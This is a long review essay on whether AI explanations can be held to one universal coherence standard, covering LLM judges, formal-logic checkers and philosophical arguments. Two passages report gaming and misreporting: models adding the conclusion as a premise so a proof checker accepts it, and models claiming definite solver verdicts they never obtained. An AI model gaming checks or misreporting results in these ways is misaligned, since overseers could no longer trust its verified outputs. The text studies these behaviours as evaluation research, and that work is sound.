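Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and smaller percentages become negative. A lower criterion means that a judge accepts more readily. In the table's averages, a plain justification lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises discriminability only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61. Across individual judges, the researchers found a significant shift in the criterion and no clear change in discriminability.

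The filler made judges slightly more likely to reject answers, and the mismatched reasoning made them much more likely to. So an explanation helps only if it supports the particular answer. On average, persuasive language added nothing to the effect of a plain justification.

The effect was strongest in judges with public parameters, while two of the six commercial judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Persuasive arguments reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% even on a set of easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. Telling judges to be conservative raised the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for one judge and lowered it by one point for another.

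The judges in this experiment graded the answer, not the coherence of the explanation. A well-argued case for a wrong answer may deserve a high coherence score. But if a judge's correctness score partly reflects how well the explanation reads, a rubric with separate marks for correctness and coherence may not keep the two separate.

### Using one evaluator for several criteria

Researchers often use a single model to score several properties of reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier examined whether this is safe by comparing other researchers' published results for evaluators tested on two criteria each.

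Whether an evaluator that is good at judging one criterion is also good at judging another depends on the pair of criteria. On commonsense questions, evaluators that were good at checking groundedness were not reliably good at checking validity. One evaluator, built to detect whether one sentence follows from another, did well on groundedness but scored over ten points below prompted language models on validity. Validity and utility were more closely related, but evaluators trained to predict whether a step leads to the right answer were still considerably worse at finding invalid steps than evaluators trained on validity. Training on steps that scored well on both validity and utility produced a strong evaluator.

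Evaluators' performance on validity and step coherence was the most closely linked. Those that were good at detecting contradictions between steps were also good at detecting missing premises. The comparison used 150 examples of each kind of error from a collection of mathematical solutions. Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that skill at one very likely transfers to the other, but stress that the criteria remain different.

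This is probably right for mathematics, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a more capable model would do better at both jobs, which would produce the correlation even if learning one job did nothing for the other. Missing premises are also unusually easy to identify in mathematics. An evaluator that detects an unexplained 42 may not be able to judge whether a pharmacist needs to see the rule of 15 mg per kilogram, and the comparison did not test transfer between tasks.

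### What agreement can establish

Raters who agree closely on one task are applying the rubric in much the same way. Any shared standard would need at least this consistency, but raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, plausible explanations made 12 of the 14 judges more likely to accept answers, so nearly all the judges on such a panel could accept the same wrong answer.

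Training raters also produces agreement. The evaluators for the mental-health benchmark discussed examples and aligned their interpretations before they began scoring. This is good practice, but it means their agreement shows that two people can learn the same convention, and they might have learned a stricter or looser one just as well.

Agreement between judges is even harder to interpret when the definition of coherence combines several qualities. The instructions for judging coherence in *TrustJudge* (2025) combine logical flow, structure, consistency of argument, organisation and readability into one score from 1 to 5, so two judges could give the same score for different reasons.

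Agreement within each task does not show that a score means the same thing on different tasks. Suppose ten pharmacists all pass an explanation that gives a child's weight and then a dose of 300 mg, with no steps in between, and ten parents all fail it. Pooling the ratings would make the rubric look unreliable, even though each group agrees perfectly and every rater may have used the rubric correctly for their own needs.

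Evidence for a shared standard would be stronger if the same people applied the same rubric to very different tasks and reached a similar kappa on each. Explanations with the same score would also have to serve their readers about equally well. The four tasks in CUBE come closest to meeting the first condition, but they share one format and one assumed audience, and nobody has tested the second condition.

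## Checking explanations with formal logic

Human raters have to learn what counts as coherent, and two teams can learn different conventions. But the definition of logical validity is the same for every task, whether the argument concerns a diagnosis, a contract or a theorem. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises (the statements it starts from) are true. Once an argument is in a formal language, a computer can check its validity without human judgment. Validity is therefore the strongest candidate for a universal standard. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose validity and faithfulness as main targets for evaluating models' reasoning.

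### How a check works

Suppose that a model writes, "The child weighs 20 kg, so the dose is 300 mg." A check could go like this:

1. A language model translates the premise as weight(child) = 20 and the conclusion as dose(child) = 300.
2. A solver, which is a program that looks for situations in which a set of formulas are all true, tests whether the premise can be true and the conclusion false. It can, for example if the dose is 200 mg, so the conclusion does not follow.
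3. The language model supplies the rule that the prose left out: for every child x, dose(x) = 15 × weight(x).
4. The solver tries again. The dose now has to be 15 × 20 = 300, so the argument is valid.

Passing this check shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If the correct rule for the drug is 10 mg per kilogram, the argument is still valid, but the dose is 50% too high.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) presented an early system of this kind, Explanation-Refiner, in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*. The system uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If a step fails, the language model revises the explanation and the proof assistant runs again.

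The same group described a successor in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025). In one example, the system has to prove that people are outside, given that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench. The proof failed at first because no premise stated that men and women are people or that a park is outside. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, 41% of explanations for everyday sentence pairs passed at first, and 95% passed after up to ten rounds of revision. For two sets of science questions, the pass rate rose from 17% to 90% and from 7% to 73%. But the initial pass rate on the same 100 sentence pairs ranged from 13% to 41% depending on the system and the language model, so pass rates partly reflect the checker.

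### Pass rates for puzzles, law and medicine

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to chains of thought. The VeriCoT system accepts a step that follows from the earlier ones. Otherwise it looks for a supporting premise in the question, the supplied documents or common sense. A step fails if the system can't translate it into formal logic, if it contradicts what the system has already accepted, or if the system finds no suitable premise to support it.

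In their main example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the model concludes that he is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report a contradiction if the model had concluded "at most 15". This seems to be a mistake, since both claims can be true, as they are for a child of 10. The step would be ungrounded by their definitions.

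The table shows results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| | Logic puzzles | Tax law | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 75.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Explanations that passed without added premises | 3.3% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Explanations that passed with added premises | 45.2% | 15.2% | 25.3% |
| Correct answers among those that passed | 94.1% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| Explanations that passed after revision | 60.1% | 25.2% | 33.4% |
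| Correct answers after revision | 74.1% | 81.4% | 82.0% |

The puzzles consist of short artificial facts and rules, such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit", and contain nearly everything a proof needs. Legal and medical explanations rely on much more unstated information. Passing the check was also a better sign that the answer was correct for puzzles. In biomedicine, answers whose explanations passed were correct only about three percentage points more often than answers overall, and with fewer than 100 such answers, that difference could easily be chance.

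Revision made more explanations pass VeriCoT's check but hardly changed how many answers were right. In one tax case, the model wrote that there might be "jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT could not express a possibility in its formal language, so the explanation failed. The model then deleted the caveat, which a lawyer might have wanted to keep, and the explanation passed.

Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. Translation problems seem to depend more on the translating model. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), five models translated clauses from confidentiality agreements, and claims about them, into code for a solver. After up to three attempts at repair, all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's code was usable, compared with 94% for GPT-OSS-120B and 71% for Llama 3.1 8B.

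Usable code can still have the wrong meaning, so *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) reports unusable code and wrong meaning separately. *Law And Order* (2026) points out that a tax program may run without errors but encode a different rule from the statute. In the contract study, the solver's verdict was right in 74.5% of cases with Claude's translations and in 42% to 60% with the other models'. Always choosing the most common verdict would have scored 48%.

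A model's report that it has run a check cannot replace running the check. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to run the solver themselves, the models often gave a definite verdict where the real solver's result was undecided. This happened in 15% of cases for the best model and 53% for the worst.

### Wrong translation, missing premise or bad inference

The best breakdown of failures comes from explanations written by people. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked 386 solutions to logic puzzles, whose writers had recorded which premises each step relied on. A language model translated 90.6% of the 1,514 steps into formal logic. Of the steps that reached the solver, 82.4% followed from their cited premises. The other 230 failed for the reasons in the table.

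| Reason for failure | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 191 | The writer concludes that some German politician sat in both the Prussian parliament and the Nazi Reichstag, but cites only the premise that Heinrich Schmidt sat in both. Another premise states that he was a German politician. |
| Bad inference | 21 | A premise denies that a Harry Styles song is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concludes that it is neither. |
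| Wrong translation | 18 | "Wildfeed is a program" becomes a formula in which Wildfeed is the name of one thing, although the puzzle's own formulas treat it as a property. |

Counting every failure as bad reasoning would therefore have overstated the number of bad inferences by a factor of about eleven. In 7 of the 18 translation failures, the mistake was in the formulas published with the puzzles. Ansari and Liza had already excluded many puzzles for this reason. Of 763 puzzles whose published formulas a program could read, 354 had formulas that did not support the official answer.

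A gap in an explanation can count as a missing premise or a bad inference, depending on which premises the checker may add. The Harry Styles song came out in 2022, so a checker who may add that fact can justify half of the conclusion. Ansari and Liza counted the step as an error because the puzzle doesn't mention the release date.

The same difficulty is more serious with contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 pairs of clauses and claims by strict logic, and 71 claims previously labelled as following from the clause became undecided. For example, one agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Under the strict labels, this does not imply that confidential information may include verbal information, because the clause never states that speech is a form of disclosure. Most lawyers would probably accept that inference. The two annotators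 agreed on only 81% of labels (a kappa of 0.63), and they mostly disagreed about whether a claim followed or needed a further assumption.

Wrong translations can also make an explanation pass when it should fail. Ansari and Liza examined 50 steps that had passed and found that four had inaccurate translations. Mistakes with "all" and "some" are especially hard to detect, because a false premise such as "all animals are mammals" can help prove a true conclusion. When Quan and colleagues removed the part of their system that corrects such mistakes, DeepSeek-V3's pass rate on one set of science questions rose from 90% to 93%, while the share of translations with these mistakes rose from 25% to 35% in a sample checked by hand.

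*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A model translates the formula back into prose and that prose into a second formula, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch reveals a mistake, but the check would miss a misreading that carries through both translations.

### How added premises can prove almost anything

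The checker has to be able to add premises, because hardly any ordinary explanation passes without them. But any argument becomes valid if the checker adds the rule "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". For example, "She keeps a parrot, so she is anaemic" becomes valid with the added premise that everyone who keeps a parrot is anaemic. VeriCoT rejects premises that contradict statements it has already accepted, but this blocks such a rule only when those statements rule out the conclusion.

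*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models exploit this freedom. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and prove the answers. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, they rarely forced a proof and usually reported failure instead, even when the prompt encouraged them to depart from a literal translation.

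The results were worse when the models had to fix the translation before starting the proof. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because it is valid, but comparing the two versions of the premises exposes the addition. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises at this stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the problem at the start, which this comparison cannot reveal. Adding a premise is not always an attempt to pass off a bad proof. In one case, GPT-5 added the conclusion as a premise and still reported that the answer was uncertain.

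Someone therefore has to decide which premises are acceptable, and logic can't do this. Feng and colleagues gave the job to a model judge, which accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the field, but considered only about four in five of them necessary. Using a model judge brings back the weaknesses of such judges where the check most needs to be reliable.

Listing the premises is still useful, perhaps more useful than the verdict. A pharmacist who sees "15 mg per kilogram" written out can check it at once. Wang and colleagues suggest having a solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would make a legal conclusion follow, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them.

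### Comparing formulas with a reference

*FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) translates an answer and a reference answer into logical formulas, turns each formula into a graph and scores how closely the graphs match. Its six measures include whether "all" and "some" apply to the same parts of both formulas, and how many changes would turn one graph into the other.

FOLBench doesn't test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so an invalid argument would get a perfect score if the reference were invalid in the same way. It also needs a reference, which is a serious limitation when an answer can have several good explanations.

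One of the measures should detect when two names have swapped places, as in "Alice is Bob's parent" and "Bob is Alice's parent". The published formula is:

match = number of shared arguments ÷ number of arguments in the reference

Here the arguments are the names Alice and Bob. Both sentences contain both names, so the match is 2 ÷ 2 = 1, a perfect score. The formula does not account for the order of the names, although the software may.

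The evidence for FOLBench is also weak. Siddiqi's abstract reports a strong correlation with expert judgement, but the experiments include no expert ratings. The experiments group sentence pairs by score, separately for equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, so they cannot show whether the scores distinguish the two kinds.

### Valid explanations that explain nothing

A larger problem is that an explanation can be translated perfectly into logic, be valid and have acceptable premises, and still explain nothing. For example, "The patient is anaemic because the patient is anaemic" is valid, since the conclusion can't be false when the premise is true, and the premise is true if the patient is anaemic.

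A checker could forbid the conclusion from appearing among the premises, but it could miss a conclusion that has been reworded. "Her haemoglobin is below the level that defines anaemia, so she is anaemic" is hardly circular for a parent who doesn't know the definition, but it only repeats the diagnosis for a doctor who wants to know the cause. Whether an explanation is harmfully circular depends on what the reader already knows and wants to find out.

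A valid argument can also give a reason to believe something without explaining why it is true. Suppose every patient on a ward who takes iron tablets is anaemic, and a woman on the ward takes them. It follows that she is anaemic, but the tablets didn't cause her anaemia.

An explanation can also be valid if it includes irrelevant remarks or leaves gaps that the solver can fill, such as the unexplained 42 in the sticker problem. Validity also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

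### Reasons that a further fact can defeat

In classical logic, adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. Legal and medical reasons often don't work like this. The heart patient's age, cholesterol and blood pressure are good reasons to think he doesn't have heart disease, but a scan that shows a blocked artery would defeat them. Philosophers call such reasons defeasible.

To make the explanation valid, a checker would need a rule such as "nobody under 50 with normal cholesterol and blood pressure has heart disease", which is false. So it must either reject a reasonable explanation or accept it with a false premise. Arguments about contracts have the same problem. Wang and colleagues note that people normally understand contractual duties to exclude illegal acts, even when the contract doesn't mention them. "The contract requires delivery, so the company must deliver" is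 therefore a good argument, but it no longer holds if delivery becomes illegal.

Classical validity is therefore the wrong test for many explanations in these fields, but other logics can represent defeasible reasons. In a conditional logic of obligation, "given A, you ought to do B" can be true while "given A and C, you ought to do B" is false. In default logic, rules hold normally, and a conclusion no longer follows once an exception is known. For statutes, *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a formal language with operators for obligation and time.

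*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compared classical first-order logic with three logics of obligation on 103 arguments, many of them from medical ethics. In one argument, a patient refuses a simple life-saving treatment while severely confused by a fever. A refusal is normally a reason not to treat, but the confusion undercuts this one because the patient can't make an autonomous decision. The treatment's benefit is still a reason to give it.

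GPT-4o, an older model, did best with a logic in which every obligation implies a permission, producing an explanation that passed the check for 78% of the arguments. Classical logic did best on commonsense arguments, and the other logics did better on ethics and on reasoning with exceptions. If a checker has to use a different logic for each field, passing the check doesn't mean the same thing in every field.

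These results show that models can write explanations that pass in several logics, but Farjami and colleagues did not test whether the logics reject bad explanations. For the patient with the fever, GPT-4o's first revision under the best-performing logic added a rule that you ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment is undercut. This rule comes close to restating the argument as a premise. Farjami and colleagues also did not try default logic, which is designed to handle exceptions. The reply is right that suitable logics exist, but it has not yet led to a reliable check for explanations in law or medicine.

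### Mathematics as the best case

Most of these difficulties don't arise in mathematics. Its definitions are exact, mathematicians largely agree on which premises a proof may use, and no new fact can invalidate a correct proof. Computers now check large numbers of proofs, and a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts establishes the formal statement.

The translation can still go wrong. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) stresses that the formal statement has to capture every important detail of the original theorem, because otherwise the computer has checked a proof of something else. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary-language proofs into Lean. Experts judged 56 of 137 proofs from its user studies to be fully correct, but the system marked 11 of these as containing an error and four as incomplete.

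Better translation would probably fix most of that, but a valid proof can still be a poor explanation. Many mathematicians want understanding as well as certainty from a proof. A proof assistant will accept a proof that works through thousands of separate cases as readily as a short one that shows why the theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to understand the theorem will learn much more from the short one.

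## Arguments for and against a universal standard

Part of a standard can be the same everywhere, as the definition of validity is, while another part varies. In the case of coherence, "universal" could apply to any of four things:

- **the definition**, if "coherent" means the same on every task
- **the measure**, if the same procedure produces the score
- **the pass mark**, if the same score is good enough everywhere
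- **the reporting**, if everyone who evaluates explanations records the same facts about how they did it

A standard can be universal in some of these ways and not in others. Body temperature has one definition, and a thermometer measures it in any mammal, but 38.5 °C is a fever in a person and normal in a dog. Similarly, an argument against a single pass mark for coherence may not be an argument against a shared definition.

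### Different fields accept different support

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin asked which features of arguments are the same in every field and which vary. *A General Theory Of Public Argumentation* (1998) recounts one of his examples, the word "impossible". Its force is nearly the same in every field, a strong denial that something can happen, but the criteria for using it vary. Lifting ten tonnes by hand is impossible because of the limits of the human body, while selling a house you don't own is impossible because of the law.

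Applied to models' explanations, Toulmin's distinction leads to this argument:

1. Each step of an explanation relies on a rule that connects the reasons to the conclusion (Toulmin called this a warrant).
2. What gives such a rule its authority (its backing) differs between fields.
3. Judging whether an explanation holds together means judging whether its rules have enough authority.
4. So explanations in different fields need different standards.

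The second premise is hard to deny, because different rules need different kinds of support. Arithmetic supports the rule that 3 packs of 14 make 42, drug trials support the dosing rule of 15 mg per kilogram, and contract law supports a company's duty to deliver.

The third premise is weaker. A grader can check that an explanation states the dosing rule, or that the reader already knows it, without checking the trials behind it. Whether the rule is right is a question of factual correctness, not coherence. "Coherent" could then work like "impossible", keeping one meaning on every task (the reader has what each step relies on) even though what the reader needs varies. The argument is therefore better evidence against a single detailed set of criteria than against a single definition.

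Theorists of argument disagree about how much relativism follows from Toulmin's view. Bermejo-Luque's *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism* argues that the model does not require relativism. Godden thinks theories for evaluating arguments would be better without the notion of fields, because it leads to a relativism they should avoid. Toulmin's later article *Reasoning in Theory and Practice* added that the best-informed people in each area keep refining its standards. If so, even a standard for a single task would need to be revised from time to time.

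### An explanation answers a question

Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the context determines what the question is. According to AcaWiki's *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, such a question has three parts: its topic, the alternatives the asker has in mind (the contrast class), and what counts as relevant to an answer.

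*Explanation's Many Contrasts* cites van Fraassen's example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The asker may want to know why Adam ate it rather than throwing it away, or why he ate the apple rather than a pear. "He was hungry" answers the first question but not the second. What counts as relevant varies too. In a story by van Fraassen, a landowner explains that he had a tower built 175 feet high in 1930 because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. An engineer who asked how a tower of that height stays up would need a different answer.

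The argument against a universal standard is that an explanation's quality depends on the question it answers, and the same words can answer one question but not another. "He is under 50 and his cholesterol is normal" is a reasonable answer to why a model classified the heart patient as "no" rather than "yes". It doesn't explain why the model classified him as "no" and another man as "yes" if both are under 50 with normal cholesterol. A score based only on the words can't be right for both questions.

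Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied to van Fraassen with a dilemma. If context alone determines what is relevant, almost anything can explain almost anything. For example, someone who thinks keeping a parrot is relevant to anaemia would have to accept the parrot as an explanation of it. If van Fraassen limits what can count as relevant, he has to accept that theories have an objective virtue besides agreeing with observations, which he wanted to avoid. The dilemma concerns scientific explanation in general, but it suggests that some limits on relevance must apply in every context.

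A shared definition can also refer to the question. It could require each step to bear on the question and its intended contrast (why this happened rather than that), and a grader could apply it to a diagnosis or a contract. Van Fraassen's view mainly counts against measures based only on the text, such as the score that Cedro and Martens calculate by shuffling sentences. But users rarely state the contrast they have in mind, so two graders may assume different contrasts and give different scores even if both apply the definition correctly.

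### Combining several criteria

Even for a fixed question, an explanation can do well on one criterion of coherence and badly on another. Suppose that three models try to solve the sticker problem, in which Ana has 16 stickers, buys 3 packs of 14 and gives her brother 8:

| Solution | Wrong calculations | Missing or unexplained numbers | Place for smooth flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Adding 42 to Ana's 16 stickers makes 58, and taking away 8 leaves 50." | 0 | 2 | Second |
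| B. "Start: 16. Packs: 3 × 14 = 42. Total: 16 + 42 = 58. Gift: 8. Left: 58 − 8 = 51." | 1 | 0 | Third |
| C. "Ana starts with 16 stickers and buys 3 packs of 14. That gives her 32 more, so she has 49, and after giving some to her brother she has 41 left." | 2 | 1 | First |

If each criterion has one vote, A beats B on calculations and flow, B beats C on calculations and missing numbers, and C beats A on missing numbers and flow. The ranking is circular, so no solution is best. Most readers would still put A first because they know that wrong sums are serious in school arithmetic, which the three rankings don't show.

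Choosing between scientific theories raises a similar problem. In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn listed five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists who share all five can still disagree, because each criterion is imprecise and they often conflict. Copernicus's astronomy needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, while Ptolemy's needed two. But calculating a planet's position took no less work in Copernicus's system, which also conflicted with the physics of the time. Kuhn concluded that scientists can weigh the criteria differently without being irrational.

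Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that the difficulty may be worse than Kuhn thought. He used a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, with criteria in place of voters and theories in place of candidates. Applied to explanations, the theorem concerns any rule that turns the criteria's rankings into one overall ranking. Arrow's four conditions become:

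- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one explanation beats another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two explanations depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides.

With at least three explanations and a finite number of criteria, no rule for combining the criteria meets all four conditions. Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable rules, whereas this argument implies there are none.

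Morreau (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply with the same main title, rejected the first condition because Kuhn's criteria can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways, so a rule need not handle every combination. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, illustrated this with a toy model with seven theories and two criteria. The data can change which theory fits best but not which is simplest, so at most 511 combinations of rankings can occur in the model. Arrow's condition would require a rule to handle more than 2.2 billion.

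Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted this point but noted that an impossibility can sometimes be proved for a much smaller range of combinations. Whether this happens with one fixed criterion and one variable criterion was still partly open. The economist John Weymark had shown that an acceptable rule exists for two such criteria if neither produces ties, but one criterion alone would then decide the order of at least one pair among any three theories.

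Morreau's objection seems even stronger for explanations, because a finished text contains a fixed number of wrong sums and missing numbers. But a universal measure has to cover all explanations, and Morreau also proved a result that applies to this case. He calls a rule neutral if it ranks two pairs of alternatives the same way whenever every criterion does. Suppose that for every way the criteria could rank three items, there are three explanations they rank that way. Then a neutral rule that respects unanimity must let one criterion always decide.

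A universal measure based on rankings would be neutral, since it would ignore whether an explanation came from law or arithmetic. Explanations are so varied that the condition about triples probably holds too. One criterion would then override all the others on every task. If that criterion were correct calculation, "58 − 8 = 50, so she has 50 left" would rank above solution B, even though it leaves out where the 58 comes from. Morreau sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics, so he would not expect one neutral rule to cover both.

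The best reply is to use more information than rankings provide, an idea Okasha took from the economist Amartya Sen. Most rubrics already do this, because they record how good an explanation is on each criterion as well as which explanation is better. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) has scientists grade theories on every criterion using the same scale, such as "Poor" to "Excellent". Infinitely many rules for combining these grades then meet eight conditions similar to Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem favours Majority Judgment, which compares theories by their middle grade and breaks ties using the grades on either side.

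In his example, an astronomer around 1600 gives these grades:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very Good |

Both theories have a middle grade of Good, and Ptolemy's wins the tie because its other two grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins. Using grades therefore avoids the impossibility but leaves Kuhn's problem of how to choose the weights.

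A single measure of coherence for every task is therefore mathematically possible. But a developer looking for faults may care most about validity, while a patient may care most about missing steps, so any single set of weights will suit some readers better than others. The method also assumes that a given grade means the same thing on every criterion. A rubric that adds 2 points for flow to 2 points for validity makes a similar assumption, usually without justification.

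### Why no measure of coherence always tracks truth

Two results in the theory of knowledge show that, at least under certain conditions, no measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherent explanations are more likely to be true. Such a guarantee would have been a good reason to use one measure everywhere.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider several sources that each report one claim. The sources are independent, meaning that each report depends only on whether its own claim is true. They are all partly reliable, to the same degree:

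reliability *r* = 1 − P(report | claim false) ÷ P(report | claim true)

Let *a*₀ be the probability, before any reports, that none of the *n* claims is false, *a*₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. After all the reports:

P(all claims true) = *a*₀ ÷ [*a*₀ + *a*₁(1 − *r*) + *a*₂(1 − *r*)² + … + *a*ₙ(1 − *r*)ⁿ]

They then show that four plausible conditions conflict:

- **Probabilism:** coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.
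- **Holism:** coherence applies to sets of claims of any size.
- **Ordering:** any two sets can be compared, and the comparisons never form a circle.
- **Separability:** if everything else is equal, we have more reason to believe the more coherent set.

"Everything else" covers the reliability of the sources. The proof still works if it also includes the initial probability that all the claims are true, as in this example with two sets of three claims:

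| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | P(all true) if *r* = 0.9 | P(all true) if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
| Set 2 | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

We have more reason to believe set 2 if the sources are very reliable, and set 1 if they are less reliable. But coherence depends only on the claims, so it can't change with the sources' reliability. A measure that ranks either set as more coherent will therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

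Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, found a gap in this proof. A measure that gave both sets the same score would not rank either one wrongly. He proved a different result, for two independent witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness is either fully reliable, and reports the claim only if it is true, or fully unreliable. An unreliable witness reports it with a probability equal to its initial probability *h*, whether or not it is true. If *r* now stands for the probability that a witness is reliable, the same for both, then:

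P(claim true, given both reports) = [*h* + *r*(1 − *h*)]² ÷ [*h* + *r*²(1 − *h*)]

Here *h* is above 0 and below 1, and *r* is above 0. If two claims have initial probabilities of 10% and 40%, agreement between the witnesses raises these to 33% and 52% when *r* is 0.1, and to 93% and 89% when *r* is 0.5. In the second case, the claim that was less likely at first becomes the more likely one. Olsson proved that any measure whose score varies with *h* will sometimes rank such cases wrongly, even when *r* is the same for both claims. Shogenji's measure has this problem. The overlap measure avoids it only by giving every case of full agreement the same score.

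Coherence may still be a rough guide to truth despite these results. Schupbach (2007), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that one can avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result by making other plausible choices about what to hold equal. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, present a measure of coherence that they found tracked truth better than rival measures, though a measure that does well overall can still fail in some cases.

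A model's explanation doesn't meet the conditions of either proof, because its sentences are not independent reports. The same model wrote them all, and each could depend on the ones before it. This makes coherence a weaker sign of truth. Olsson notes that agreement between witnesses is worthless if they worked out their story together. A score for a single explanation should therefore not be presented as the probability that it is correct.

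Coherence can still matter because readers can more easily check or use an explanation that has no gaps or conflicting claims, even when its conclusion is false. The two results are therefore not an objection to a universal standard intended only to make explanations easier to check or use.

Bovens and Hartmann consider Ordering the weakest of the four conditions, because some sets of claims may not be comparable. Dropping it would allow a partial ranking, in which an explanation with a contradiction ranks below the same explanation with the contradiction removed, but a diagnosis and a proof may not be comparable. A single pass mark would be hard to use with such a ranking, because some explanations would be neither above nor below the mark.

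### Faults that seem to count everywhere

The best argument for a universal standard is that some faults, such as self-contradiction, circular reasoning and reliance on an undefined quantity, seem to make an explanation worse on any task. If graders can recognise these faults on any task, a standard could list them without specifying anything else.

A universal standard that treats contradiction as a fault must count only contradictions between claims that the explanation asserts, which excludes suppositions, quotations and steps that the writer has withdrawn. For example, to prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, N, and then deliberately contradicts this by pointing out that N + 1 is larger. The standard should also exclude conflicts with accepted beliefs. Otherwise, Copernicus's theory would have failed it for contradicting the physics of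 the time.

A deliberate simplification is a harder case. A teacher might say, "You can't take 5 from 3, so we go below zero: 3 − 5 = −2." Strictly, the teacher has said that the subtraction is impossible and then done it. Adding "using only the counting numbers" would remove the contradiction but might confuse a young child. The contradiction is still a fault, but a good teacher might accept it. A universal standard can therefore count contradiction as a fault in any explanation without failing every explanation that contains one.

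**Circularity.** An explanation is faulty if it offers a claim as support for itself, but not merely because it describes causes that reinforce each other. "He sleeps badly because he is anxious, and he is anxious because he sleeps badly" may be a good explanation, because each bad night can cause anxiety the next day. If the writer supports a claim by rewording it, whether the explanation is circular can depend on what the reader knows, as in the earlier example of anaemia and low haemoglobin.

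**An undefined quantity.** This fault is better described as a quantity that the intended reader needs to trace and can't, because some quantities can be left unspecified. Algebra depends on sentences such as "Let x be the number of stickers left." A proof may refer to "some constant C" whose value nobody needs, and a pharmacist may not need to see the dosing rule.

These cases narrow the definitions of all three faults, but the narrower definitions make sense on every task. To apply them, a grader needs to know what the writer is asserting, who the reader is and what the reader wants to do. The argument therefore supports a shared definition of some faults better than it supports an automatic measure of them.

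Simulatability, or how well an observer can predict a model's answers from its explanations, can supplement a coherence score but can't replace it. It could serve as a neutral test because it applies to many different tasks, but it doesn't measure coherence. Suppose a model says no for every patient under 50 and explains, "He is under 50, and heart disease is common at that age, so he does not have it." The stated reason supports the opposite answer, but an observer who notices the age limit will predict the model's answers well. Conversely, GPT-4's explanation about pork in Casablanca was coherent but led readers to the wrong prediction.

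### What standards bodies have agreed

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI:

- A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- Its intended users should be able to understand them.
- The explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
- The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

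None of NIST's four principles is specifically about coherence. An incoherent explanation may well fail the second, but that depends on the audience and the purpose. The third is close to faithfulness. The principles are guidance, not a test that a product can pass, so NIST's document is universal only in naming the properties to consider.

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It describes approaches to meeting the aims that different groups have for explanations of AI systems. It offers a common framework for choosing among methods but does not set a single measure or pass mark for coherence in free prose.

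### A shared core with standards for each task

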